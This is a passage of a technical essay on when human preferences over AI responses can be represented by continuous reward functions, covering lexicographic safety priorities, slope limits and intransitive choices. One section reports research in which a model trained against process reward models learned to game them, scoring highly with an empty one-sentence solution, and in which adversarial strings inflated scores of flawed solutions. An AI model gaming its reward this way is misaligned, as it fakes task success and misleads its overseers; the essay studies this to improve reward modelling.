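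If an annotator reports that two responses are equally good, both responses must have the same reward. We therefore merge tied responses into one point, including those linked by a chain of ties, and again look for a cycle among the strict verdicts. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, no reward fits. This rule is too strict for annotators who use the tie button to mean "too close to call", because their ties show only that the reward gap is small.

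Finite data can therefore refute transitivity if the annotator makes no mistakes, but they can never refute continuity. If the inspector who rejects parts of 1 metre or more tests parts measuring 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 metre, the verdicts fit a continuous function that is constant up to 0.999 metres and then falls steadily until 1 metre. If the inspector then accepts a part of 0.9999 metres, a steeper function fits. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, similarly call the Archimedean condition "not directly testable". However many equal steps have failed to reach a target, more steps might reach it.

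### Infinitely many responses around one point

An infinite set of verdicts can rule out a continuous reward even when every finite subset allows one. Suppose each response's embedding is a single number, with good responses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and bad ones at −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on. The judge prefers every good response to every bad one and is indifferent within each group.

A reward of 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones represents this preference. This reward is continuous on the set of responses because no response is the limit of others. But a reward model can score any vector, including the zero vector. Good responses with reward 1 and bad responses with reward 0 both get arbitrarily close to the zero vector, so no reward assigned there makes the function continuous.

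The ties are essential to this example. If the judge had said only that every good response beats every bad one, r(x) = x would fit. We can construct an example without ties by adding two responses, P at 2 and Q at 3, such that every good response beats P, P beats Q, and Q beats every bad response. A continuous reward would then have to be at least r(P) and at most r(Q) at 0, which is impossible because r(P) > r(Q).

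Debreu's second-countable theorem guarantees a continuous reward on the set of actual embeddings, but that reward may not extend continuously to the space around them. A continuous extension always exists if the set is closed, as every finite set is. In this example the set is not closed because 0 is missing.

Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, remark that no scientific situation seems strictly to require infinite data. A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs. Any complete and transitive ranking of them that treats inputs with the same embedding as equally good can therefore be represented by a continuous reward function on the whole embedding space, though this function may have to be extremely steep.

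### How steep the reward has to be

Suppose judges pick A over B 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap must be ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the two embeddings are 0.01 apart, the reward has to rise at an average rate of 294 per unit of distance. At the distance of 1.146 reported for two nearly identical texts, an average rate of 2.57 would be enough.

| Choice probability | Reward gap | Slope needed at distance 0.01 | Slope needed at distance 1.146 |
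|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 41 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 110 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 294 | 2.57 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 460 | 4.01 |

These slopes depend on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every vector by 100 and dividing the last layer's weights by 100 leaves all rewards unchanged but divides the slopes by 100. A slope is therefore informative only relative to the typical distances and reward gaps in the same model.

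For a linear last layer, the steepest slope equals the length of its weight vector. If training keeps this length below 10, two responses whose embeddings are 0.01 apart can differ in reward by at most 0.1, and the model gives neither more than a 52.5% chance of being preferred. If a network puts "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" this close together, the model can't strongly favor one over the other unless the earlier layers move them apart.

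A limit on steepness can conflict with the data even if the two responses in each comparison are far apart. Suppose A beats B and C beats D, each 95% of the time, while B is 0.01 from C and D is 0.01 from A. These preferences do not form a cycle, but they would if B and C were identical and D and A were identical. With a maximum slope of L, the reward rises by at least 2.94 from B to A and again from D to C, and falls by at most 0.01L from A to D and again from C to B. The total change over this round trip is zero, so 0.02L must be at least 5.89, and L must again be at least 294.

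The general rule extends the one for cycles. A round trip now consists of steps from a loser to the winner and jumps between any two embeddings. A reward with slope at most L can produce the required gaps exactly when, on every round trip, the gaps add up to no more than L times the total length of the jumps. The proof is similar. We set the reward r(v) of each data point v to the largest total over all routes ending at v, where a route's total is the sum of its required gaps minus L times the total length of its jumps. This maximum is finite because no round trip has a positive total. To extend r to any other vector z, we take the smallest value of r(v) + L·|z − v| over all data points v, where |z − v| is the distance from z to v.

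With a fixed limit on the slope and fixed minimum gaps, continuity is therefore a testable assumption, because finitely many comparisons can violate it.

### Strength of preference on a finite set

Alt and Hosoya assigned numbers to strength of preference by finding alternatives exactly halfway between others, which exist in a connected space. A finite set of texts may contain no halfway responses, so we have to check directly whether any scores fit the judge's comparisons of changes between responses.

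Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown scores. If the change from A to B is a greater gain than the change from C to D, then f(B) − f(A) > f(D) − f(C). A difference representation exists exactly when all these inequalities have a common solution. Consider three comparisons among six responses:

- A → B is a greater gain than C → D.
- E → D is a greater gain than F → B.
- C → A is a greater gain than E → F.

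Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not, because adding the inequalities gives f(B) + f(D) − f(C) − f(E) on both sides, and a number cannot be greater than itself. Dana Scott proved in 1964 that a complete ranking of changes on a finite set has a difference representation exactly when no list of comparisons that includes a strict one cancels out in this way. The list may repeat a comparison.

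Suppes, in *Measurement*, explains why Scott's condition is harder to check than transitivity. Transitivity can be checked on three alternatives at a time, however many there are. Scott's condition is an infinite family of conditions, and larger sets require checks on ever larger groups of alternatives. Scott and Suppes had already shown that no finite list of conditions would be enough if the conditions only restrict the given alternatives and do not require others to exist. For any particular dataset, though, a computer can solve the inequalities by linear programming. Ten responses have 45 pairs and 990 comparisons between pairs, which is a small problem.

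We can use the same calculation to check whether choice frequencies on a finite set fit any increasing link function. We treat a higher frequency as a greater change and look for scores that satisfy the resulting inequalities.

If there is a solution, it is usually not unique, as in the tea and biscuit example. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many reports of equal differences are needed to make it unique. Suppose the judge ranks four responses D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A, and reports that A → B equals B → C and that A → C equals C → D. The scores must then be 0, 1, 2 and 4, up to the choice of zero and unit. These two independent equations determine the ratios of the three gaps. In general, *n* gaps require *n* − 1 independent equations, because strict inequalities can only narrow the range of possible ratios.

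A reward model trained on a finite set learns one set of reward gaps, even when the data allow several. The network's architecture and training determine which set it learns.

### Continuity in the prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but a reward model scores responses to many prompts, and similar prompts should presumably lead to similar rankings. Suppose the prompt states the outdoor temperature and asks whether to wear a coat, and the two possible responses are "yes" and "no". At any given temperature there are only two alternatives, so the preference is trivially continuous. But if the judge strictly prefers "yes" below 15 degrees and "no" from 15 degrees up, no reward function that represents these preferences can be continuous in the temperature. If one were, the difference between the two responses' rewards would be zero at some temperature, and the judge would have to be indifferent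 there.

The condition must therefore cover prompts and responses together. Suppose a sequence of prompts converges to x, and two sequences of responses converge to y and z. If each response in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second for the corresponding prompt, then y must be at least as good as z for prompt x. The coat example violates this condition because "yes" is better at every temperature just below 15 degrees but worse at 15 degrees.

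Vladimir Levin proved in 1983 that, when the judge's ranking for each prompt is transitive, this condition is sufficient for a single function r(x, y), continuous in prompt and response together, to rank the responses to every prompt correctly. The theorem allows the prompts to form any metric space, but the responses must form a space that is second-countable and locally compact, which means that every point has a compact neighbourhood. Vectors with a fixed number of coordinates meet both requirements. *Continuous utility functions on submetrizable hemicompact k-spaces* (Caterino, Ceppitelli and Maccarino, 2009) states the theorem and extends it to some spaces without a distance.

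When the prompts also form a second-countable, locally compact space, the proof treats each prompt with its response as one object and compares two objects only if they share a prompt, as in pairwise training data. The relation is therefore incomplete, since it never ranks a poem against an answer about the sky. Levin's method finds a countable family of continuous functions, none of which contradicts the relation. Whenever A is strictly better than B, at least one of these functions gives A the higher value. The method then rescales each function to lie between −1 and 1 and adds them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If A is strictly better than B, no function gives B the higher value and at least one gives A the higher value, so the sum also gives A the higher value.

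Joint continuity also requires the offset to vary continuously with the prompt, because adding a discontinuous offset to a continuous r would make the sum discontinuous. This excludes sudden jumps between similar prompts, but it does not make scores comparable across prompts.

### What growing data recover

Even if continuity cannot be refuted, it matters because without it, a verdict on one pair would tell us nothing about similar pairs. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study how much continuity helps an experimenter who keeps collecting choices. On ordinary spaces of goods, if two continuous preferences agree on every pair from a dense set (one with members arbitrarily close to every alternative), they must agree everywhere. Infinitely many choices, covering every such pair, would therefore reveal the whole preference.

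Any finite number of choices can leave the rank of an alternative that was never offered almost entirely open. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) gives an example in which a judge prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter never offers 0. For each whole number k from 2 up, let u_k fall linearly from 1 at 0 to 0 at 1/k, then rise linearly to 1 at 1. This function ranks all numbers from 1/k upwards correctly. If k is large enough, u_k fits every choice made so far, yet it ranks 0, the worst alternative, level with 1, the best. More choices can require a larger k, but they never rule out this error.

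Chambers and colleagues prove a stronger result for alternatives that form a box in n-dimensional space. For any continuous preference the judge has, there is a sequence of continuous preferences, one for each stage, that converges to complete indifference even though each preference fits all the choices at its stage.

Limiting the slope would not solve this problem on its own. Dividing u_k by k keeps its slope at or below 1 without changing the ranking. The experimenter also has to prevent the reward from becoming flat. Chambers and colleagues call a preference locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. They prove that any preferences that fit the growing data converge to the judge's true one under these conditions:

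- The alternatives form a separable, locally compact space with a complete metric.
- The experimenter considers only a class of continuous, locally strict preferences that contains the true one and also contains all its own limits.
- The alternatives offered are dense in the space, and the judge eventually compares every pair of them.

The theorem does not require transitivity. We can meet the second condition by assuming that more of every good is always better, or by keeping the slopes of the utility function between two positive limits. Nonconstant linear rewards on a fixed embedding also meet it, because we can rescale every weight vector to length 1, and a limit of such vectors also has length 1. Enough comparisons would then determine the direction of the weight vector. The third condition is unrealistic for text, though, because the embeddings of finitely many texts are never dense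 in the space.

The result extends to judges who make mistakes. Unless the judge is indifferent between two alternatives, the chance of choosing the better one must exceed one half, but it can otherwise vary freely between pairs. The experimenter draws the alternatives independently at random from a distribution that covers the whole space and almost never produces a tie. The estimate is the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest observed choices, and it converges to the true preference in probability. This method needs no link function. In Xing's example, A won a majority against each rival, but the best Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first. Minimising contradictions would rank A first. However, small changes to a network's weights usually leave the number of contradictions unchanged, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

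Chambers and colleagues point out that when estimated preferences converge, some choice of reward functions representing them will also converge, but an arbitrary choice need not. If r ranks the responses correctly, so do 10r and 100r, so the estimated rewards could keep growing after the ranking has settled.

These theorems guarantee convergence in the limit, and stronger assumptions also give a rate. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with an input of d coordinates. It bounds the regret, which is the average true reward lost by picking the response that the trained model scores highest. If the smoothness assumption is roughly a limit on the reward's slope, the bound after N comparisons is proportional to N^(−1/(3(d + 2))). For ten coordinates the exponent is −1/36, so halving the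 bound takes about 69 billion times as many comparisons. If the best response to almost every prompt wins by a clear margin, the exponent approaches −1/12, and halving the bound takes about 4,100 times as many.

For an embedding with thousands of coordinates, smoothness alone gives almost no guarantee with any realistic amount of data. Real reward models may still learn much faster than these worst-case bounds suggest, for instance if the embeddings of actual texts vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

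## Discontinuous preferences: strict priorities and categorical rules

No finite dataset can refute continuity, but a principle that covers every possible response can. One such principle is a strict priority, or lexicographic preference, which ranks responses by one criterion, such as safety, and uses a second, such as helpfulness, only to break exact ties. If safety varies continuously, no reward function can represent this preference, not even a discontinuous one. A reward function can represent a categorical rule, such as "anything unsafe is worse than anything safe", but it usually can't be continuous if responses vary gradually from safe to unsafe.

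### Why a strict priority has no reward function

Let (x₁, x₂) be a response with safety x₁ and helpfulness x₂, each any number from 0 to 1. The lexicographic preference is complete and transitive but not continuous. The responses (1/2, 0), (1/3, 0), (1/4, 0) and so on are all safer than (0, 1) and therefore better, but they converge to (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

A discontinuous preference can still have a reward function, as the inspector who rejects parts of 1 metre or more showed. The lexicographic preference has none. Suppose that some function u represented it. At every safety level a, the response (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so the values from u(a, 0) to u(a, 1) form an interval of positive length. If b is a higher safety level, (b, 0) is better than (a, 1), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. Since no two intervals overlap, each would need its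 own rational number, as in Fishburn's ranking of numbers by their distance from zero. This is impossible because there are more safety levels between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

The proof uses only two levels of helpfulness. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) gives an example of this kind, in which the second criterion is always 0 or 1. The result changes if safety takes whole-number values and helpfulness can be anything from 0 to 1. The reward 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is safety and x₂ is helpfulness, then represents the strict priority exactly, because each extra level of safety adds 2 to the reward and helpfulness can add at most 1.

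*A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) describes the same problem for bundles that combine divisible goods with goods that come in whole units. No utility function can represent a ranking that puts the divisible goods first and breaks ties by the number of whole units, even though the ranking is continuous in the divisible goods when the number of units is fixed.

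### Why a categorical rule forces a jump

Suppose every response is either safe or unsafe and has a quality q between 0 and 1. A judge ranks any safe response above any unsafe one and ranks responses within each category by quality. A reward of q for unsafe responses and 2 + q for safe ones represents this preference.

If a continuous reward also represented this preference, the preference would be continuous. Let s be a worst safe response and t a best unsafe one. The safe responses are exactly those at least as good as s, and the unsafe responses are exactly those at most as good as t, so both sets would be closed. This is impossible if the space is connected, because a connected space cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty closed sets.

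This argument needs a worst safe response and a best unsafe one. A judge who always prefers lower risk, and calls any risk below 1% safe, also ranks every safe response above every unsafe one, but the negative of the risk is a continuous reward function for this judge. There is no worst safe response, because safe responses can have risks arbitrarily close to 1%, and the judge treats crossing 1% like any other increase in risk.

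If crossing the border must change the reward by some minimum amount, no continuous reward exists, whether or not there are extreme responses. Suppose judges pick the safe response at least 90% of the time in every comparison with an unsafe one. Under Bradley–Terry, every safe response must then score at least ln 9 (about 2.2) more than every unsafe one. This leaves a gap in the reward's values, which a continuous function on a connected space cannot have.

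### Leaving a gap between safe and unsafe

The reward can jump between unsafe and safe responses and still be continuous if no responses lie near the boundary. Suppose we remove the borderline responses, so that every remaining safe response is at least some fixed distance from every unsafe one. Then no sequence of safe responses can converge to an unsafe one, or the reverse, so both sets are closed among the remaining responses. If quality q varies continuously, so does a reward that equals q for unsafe responses and 2 + q for safe ones. Blackorby and colleagues extend their representation theorem to alternatives that form several connected pieces, and their continuity condition allows every member of one piece to be better than every member of another.

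Some developers create a gap in the training data when they select response pairs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a pair only if the two responses' risk scores differ by more than a set amount and the preferred response's risk is below a set limit. Suppose risk runs from 0 to 1, the required difference is 0.5 and the preferred response must score below 0.2. Every rejected response has a risk above 0.5, so no training response falls between 0.2 and 0.5. But the trained chatbot can write responses in that range, and the reward model has to score them without any examples.

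A continuous reward has to change somewhere in the gap, and where it changes determines which errors it makes. Let d be a response's distance from the nearest unsafe response, and choose a margin w. The reward

r = q + 2·min(1, d/w)

is continuous if q is. Unsafe responses score at most 1, and safe responses at least w from the border score at least 2. The only misranked responses are safe ones within w of the border, some of which score too low. As long as the candidates include one safe response outside this margin, the highest-scoring candidate is safe. This guarantee depends on knowing where the border is, which a network has to learn from examples.

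### How many comparisons a weighted sum gets wrong

For a strict priority on a continuum, a continuous reward must either contradict some of the judge's preferences or ignore helpfulness. Suppose f is continuous and never scores a worse response above a better one. If b > a, then f(b, 0) is at least f(a, 1). Letting b approach a shows that f(a, 0) is also at least f(a, 1). But (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so f(a, 1) is at least f(a, 0). The two scores are therefore equal, and all levels of helpfulness in between get the same score. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, studies families of utility functions instead of single functions, and finds that continuity reduces the family for a lexicographic preference to one function and its positive multiples. Using several continuous functions together therefore still does not capture the preference for helpfulness.

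This conflict does not arise on a finite scale. If both criteria have K levels, numbered from 0 to K − 1, the reward K·x₁ + x₂ represents the strict priority exactly. With ten levels, the reward is a two-digit number whose first digit is the safety level. Rating scales usually have few levels, so a reward function can easily represent a strict priority between ratings.

On the unit square, consider the weighted sum x₁ + 0.1·x₂. It gives (0.50, 0.9) a score of 0.59 and (0.52, 0.1) a score of 0.53, although the second response is safer. To find how often this happens, draw two responses at random and let h be the difference in their helpfulness. With a weight of ε on helpfulness, the sum misranks the pair if the less safe response is the more helpful one, which happens half the time, and the safety difference is less than εh. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is below t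 with probability 2t − t². Since h averages 1/3 and h² averages 1/6, the error rate is

½ · (2ε/3 − ε²/6) = ε/3 − ε²/12.

For ε = 0.1, the error rate is 3.25%. The misranked pairs all differ in safety by less than 0.1, and by 0.025 on average. A weight of 0.01 reduces the error rate to 0.33% but makes helpfulness harder to learn, because noise in the safety scores can easily outweigh it.

### What happens under optimisation

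An error rate for random pairs is a poor guide to the responses that a developer ends up with, because the developer selects for high scores. In the table, the candidates are random points in the unit square, and the developer keeps the one with the highest x₁ + 0.1·x₂.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the winner is not the safest | Average safety lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.004 |
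| 100 | 61% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.005 |

With more candidates, the best ones are closer together near the top of the safety scale, so helpfulness determines the winner more often. Selecting from more candidates therefore makes errors more likely, but the errors stay small. Helpfulness can add at most 0.1 to the score, so the winner is never more than 0.1 less safe than the safest candidate. The average loss is even smaller with 1,000 candidates than with 100.

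Under a categorical rule, however, a response just across the border may be almost identical to a safe one and still be unsafe. Helpfulness may rise towards the border, for instance because more detailed chemistry answers are both more useful and more dangerous. Optimisation then pushes responses towards the border, where a small error in its learned position can produce an unsafe answer.

Experiments confirm that optimisation can find errors in learned rewards. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, using only the scores of a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. With one reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The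 language model had learned to write a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution, and that sentence contained no wrong step to penalise. The researchers also rephrased the solutions from the Skywork run without changing their mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, against 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, with mixed results. On new problems, the best string raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 with Skywork-1.5B, but only from 0.320 to 0.377 with the larger Skywork-7B. With Qwen-7B the score fell, although reinforcement learning had easily exploited that model. The models' scoring errors are much larger than the near-ties of a weighted sum. An empty solution is far worse than a correct one, so the fault lies in what the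 models learned, and a discontinuous reward could have the same fault.

### Strict priorities or steep trade-offs?

Whether this matters depends partly on whether people really have strict priorities. Knoblauch mentions an argument that reasonable people cannot have them, because reasonable preferences should have a utility function. This argument is circular. The economist John Chipman instead held that utility is by nature a lexicographically ordered vector. According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he objected that real-valued utility requires a countable set of alternatives that separates all the others, a condition he thought had no intuitive economic appeal.

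A better argument against strict priorities is that they would make the second criterion almost irrelevant. Two responses rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a judge who cared about every difference in risk would almost never consider helpfulness. A judge more plausibly sorts risk into a few levels and compares helpfulness when responses fall in the same level, but that preference has a reward function.

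One deliberate choice of a less safe but more helpful response refutes a strict priority on safety. Choices can hardly establish such a priority, because any finite set of lexicographic verdicts also fits a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' votes between medical answers with their safety ratings of the same answers. Depending on the safety dimension, 39.0% to 46.0% of votes went to an answer rated no safer than the other answer, and in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety dimension.

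These figures show that safety does not explain every vote, but they are weaker evidence against a strict priority for safety than they look, because "no safer" includes ties, which a judge with that priority would decide on other grounds. The share of votes for answers rated strictly less safe would be better evidence.

Strict priorities are easier to find in organisations than in individuals. Knoblauch imagines a team of executives who each have an ordinary utility function. The top executive chooses between two options unless indifferent, in which case the next executive decides, and so on. The team's preference is lexicographic even if none of the executives has lexicographic preferences.

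Developers can build such a procedure into their labels, as *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) does for one of its baselines. If both replies are harmless, the more helpful one wins. Otherwise, the more harmless one wins. Because each reply is either harmless or not, this rule is categorical, and a single number per reply can represent it if the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are consistent.

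*SPA* (2025) describes the goal as lexicographic optimisation, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second, but rejects fully optimising harmlessness before helpfulness as infeasible. It approximates the goal with preference pairs, including pairs in which one answer is at least as good as the other on both criteria. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks these pairs correctly, so a model can learn which criterion comes first only from pairs in which the criteria conflict.

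### Rewards with more than one number

A developer who wants a strict priority can keep two scores and compare them in order. In a network, both scores can be continuous functions of the embedding, so that only the comparison rule is discontinuous. Knoblauch uses a stricter notion of continuity, in which the ranking itself determines which alternatives and which score vectors are close. Under this notion, a continuous vector-valued utility exists only if an ordinary utility function represents the ranking in some neighbourhood of every alternative. The example with a second criterion of 0 or 1 does not meet this condition, so replacing a number with a vector does not always restore continuity.

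Reinforcement learning also averages rewards over random outcomes, or lotteries. In 1954, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He showed that preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes still have an expected utility if they are complete, transitive and satisfy independence, but the utility is a list of numbers that the judge compares in order. If the list has two numbers, adding a multiple of the first to the second never changes the ranking, but adding a multiple of the second to the first can.

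Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a simple condition under which exactly two numbers are needed. Their "Safety First" axiom introduces one unsafe outcome and requires every lottery over safe outcomes to be better than every lottery with any chance of the unsafe one. The axiom contradicts continuity. Suppose safe outcome A is better than safe outcome B. A mixture of A and the unsafe outcome is worse than B if it includes any chance of the unsafe outcome, and better than B if it includes none. Continuity requires some mixture to be exactly as good as B, but none is. The paper therefore drops continuity for lotteries that include the unsafe outcome and keeps it for lotteries over safe outcomes.

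The resulting utility is the pair (0, v) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility v, and (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome. When we average these pairs over a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the probability of safety multiplied by the average utility of the safe outcomes, and it matters only when two lotteries are equally safe.

Suppose one chatbot has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe response and an average utility of 0.9 when safe, while another has a 0.09% chance and an average of 0.2. Safety First ranks the second higher. A single reward that subtracts a penalty for unsafe responses gives the same ranking only if the penalty is greater than about 7,000, and any fixed penalty will misrank some pair of chatbots whose risks differ by less. So even if a single number can represent a categorical rule when judges rank finished responses, the rule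 may need two numbers when the developer ranks chatbots by their average reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to lexicographic Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes a series of actions and collects a vector of rewards. They add a memorylessness axiom, under which a past event either leaves the ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes all futures equally good, as a terminal event does. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then

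u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ),

where r(e) is a reward vector and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the role of a discount factor. The matrix lets higher-priority utilities affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse. In the Safety First case, each event's ordinary reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the sequence stays safe.

An alternative is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on risk. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, this approach violates independence as well as continuity. The best policy may need to choose actions at random, and the best fixed policy may depend on the starting state. By contrast, a finite lexicographic process always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The proof assumes that every criterion is discounted, but the safety coordinate in the Safety First model is not, so that model needs a separate argument.

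Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off "may be less common in practice", and that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, when there are finitely many policies to rank, a large enough penalty always reproduces the lexicographic order.

### How scores respond to small edits

A good reward model's score should barely change when an edit preserves the meaning and change sharply when a small edit reverses it. Correctness is categorical, and one character can separate a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers have tested reward models on both requirements since 2025.

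Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to an existing benchmark of response pairs and tested ten leading reward models. The edits, which included paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, were meant to preserve which response was better. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. One edit swapped these formats, and one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Among seven models of the same type, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

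Wu and colleagues also trained their own model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Across all edits, accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 7.9 percentage points with the penalty and 15.3 without it, but accuracy on the unedited pairs was lower with the penalty, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%. The penalty also helped with edits that were not paraphrases. When they used the two models to select or train on the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of cases.

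*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that reward models' preferences survive paraphrasing, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds paraphrases that reverse correct preferences, even in strong models. The second paper's method searches for the words that most affect the score and rewrites them until the preference flips, so its results don't show how common such paraphrases are.

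The wording of the prompt can also affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rephrases a robot's goal while keeping its recorded movements the same. Many general-purpose vision-language models then assign a different reward, while the rewards from models trained specifically to judge robot movements change much less.

Tiwari and colleagues tested both requirements on the same two models. They edited mathematics problems and solutions, and measured the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

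| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution kept | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing has almost no effect on either model's scores, but changing a few digits sharply changes the Qwen model's scores. A continuous network's score can therefore change steeply when the meaning changes and hardly at all when it does not. However, a false assumption hardly lowers the Skywork model's average score, and individual results vary widely. The Qwen model gives some solutions with a false assumption almost the lowest possible score, while the scores of many others barely change.

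*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) uses even smaller edits. Its reward comes from a second network, the distinguisher, in a setup modelled on the Turing test. For each of four kinds of task, the experiment compared 100 correct responses with copies containing the smallest edit that a checker confirmed made them wrong, such as a different final number or "equal" changed to "not equal" in a program. The correct version received the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, and the edit affected the reward more than adding a harmless comment at the start did. But in two of the tasks, the edit changed only the final answer, so the distinguisher may have detected a contradiction with the preceding reasoning rather than the error itself.

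None of these experiments measured distances between embeddings, so they do not test continuity directly. If a paraphrase changes the score, the network may have placed the two equivalent texts far apart, or it may have placed them close together where the reward changes steeply. Wu and colleagues' penalty on score differences can help in either case.

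## Intransitive and incomplete judgements of a single person

A judge with strict priorities still ranks every pair of responses consistently, but one whose preferences form a cycle, or who has no view on some pairs, has no complete ranking for a reward function to reproduce. Psychologists have looked for such judges since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles.

### Tversky's gambles

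A reasonable rule can produce a cycle. Suppose an employer prefers the more intelligent of two applicants, but treats a difference of 3 IQ points or less as noise and in that case picks the more experienced one. X has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence.

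Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder and designed five gambles to catch people using it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, and between the two furthest apart, a and e, by the chance of winning.

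In a first session, 18 Harvard students made these choices three times each, and eight showed the expected pattern. Those eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle. The table shows some of the first participant's choices and the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit all ten pairs.

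| Choice | Observed | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 48% |
| b over c | 85% | 56% |
| c over d | 80% | 48% |
| d over e | 85% | 49% |
| a over e | 15% | 51% |

The fitted rewards are almost equal because each gamble won about half of its comparisons. Someone who saw only the rewards would conclude that this participant hardly cared which gamble to play.

The fourth participant described the rule almost exactly, as choosing the higher prize when the chances are close and the higher chance when they are far apart. When asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

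The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 did when the prizes differed by less.

### Real cycles or changing preferences?

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a transitive ranking every time they choose. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places, A, B and C. The professor teaches in a different classroom each day, so the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. Over many weeks, the professor picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three.

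Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment but the ranking may change. Whenever A is above B and B is above C, A is also above C. The share of moments when both hold is at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1, so

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

With up to five alternatives and no ties, some mixture of rankings can produce the choice frequencies if and only if every triple satisfies this triangle inequality. The professor's choices satisfy it. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time satisfies it only if they pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would violate the inequality even though all the majorities are transitive.

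For six of Tversky's eight participants, the observed frequencies violated at least one triangle inequality, but the violations were statistically significant only for the third participant. This participant always picked d over e and picked a over d 60% of the time. Under any mixture of transitive rankings, they would then pick a over e at least 60% of the time, but they did so only 25% of the time.

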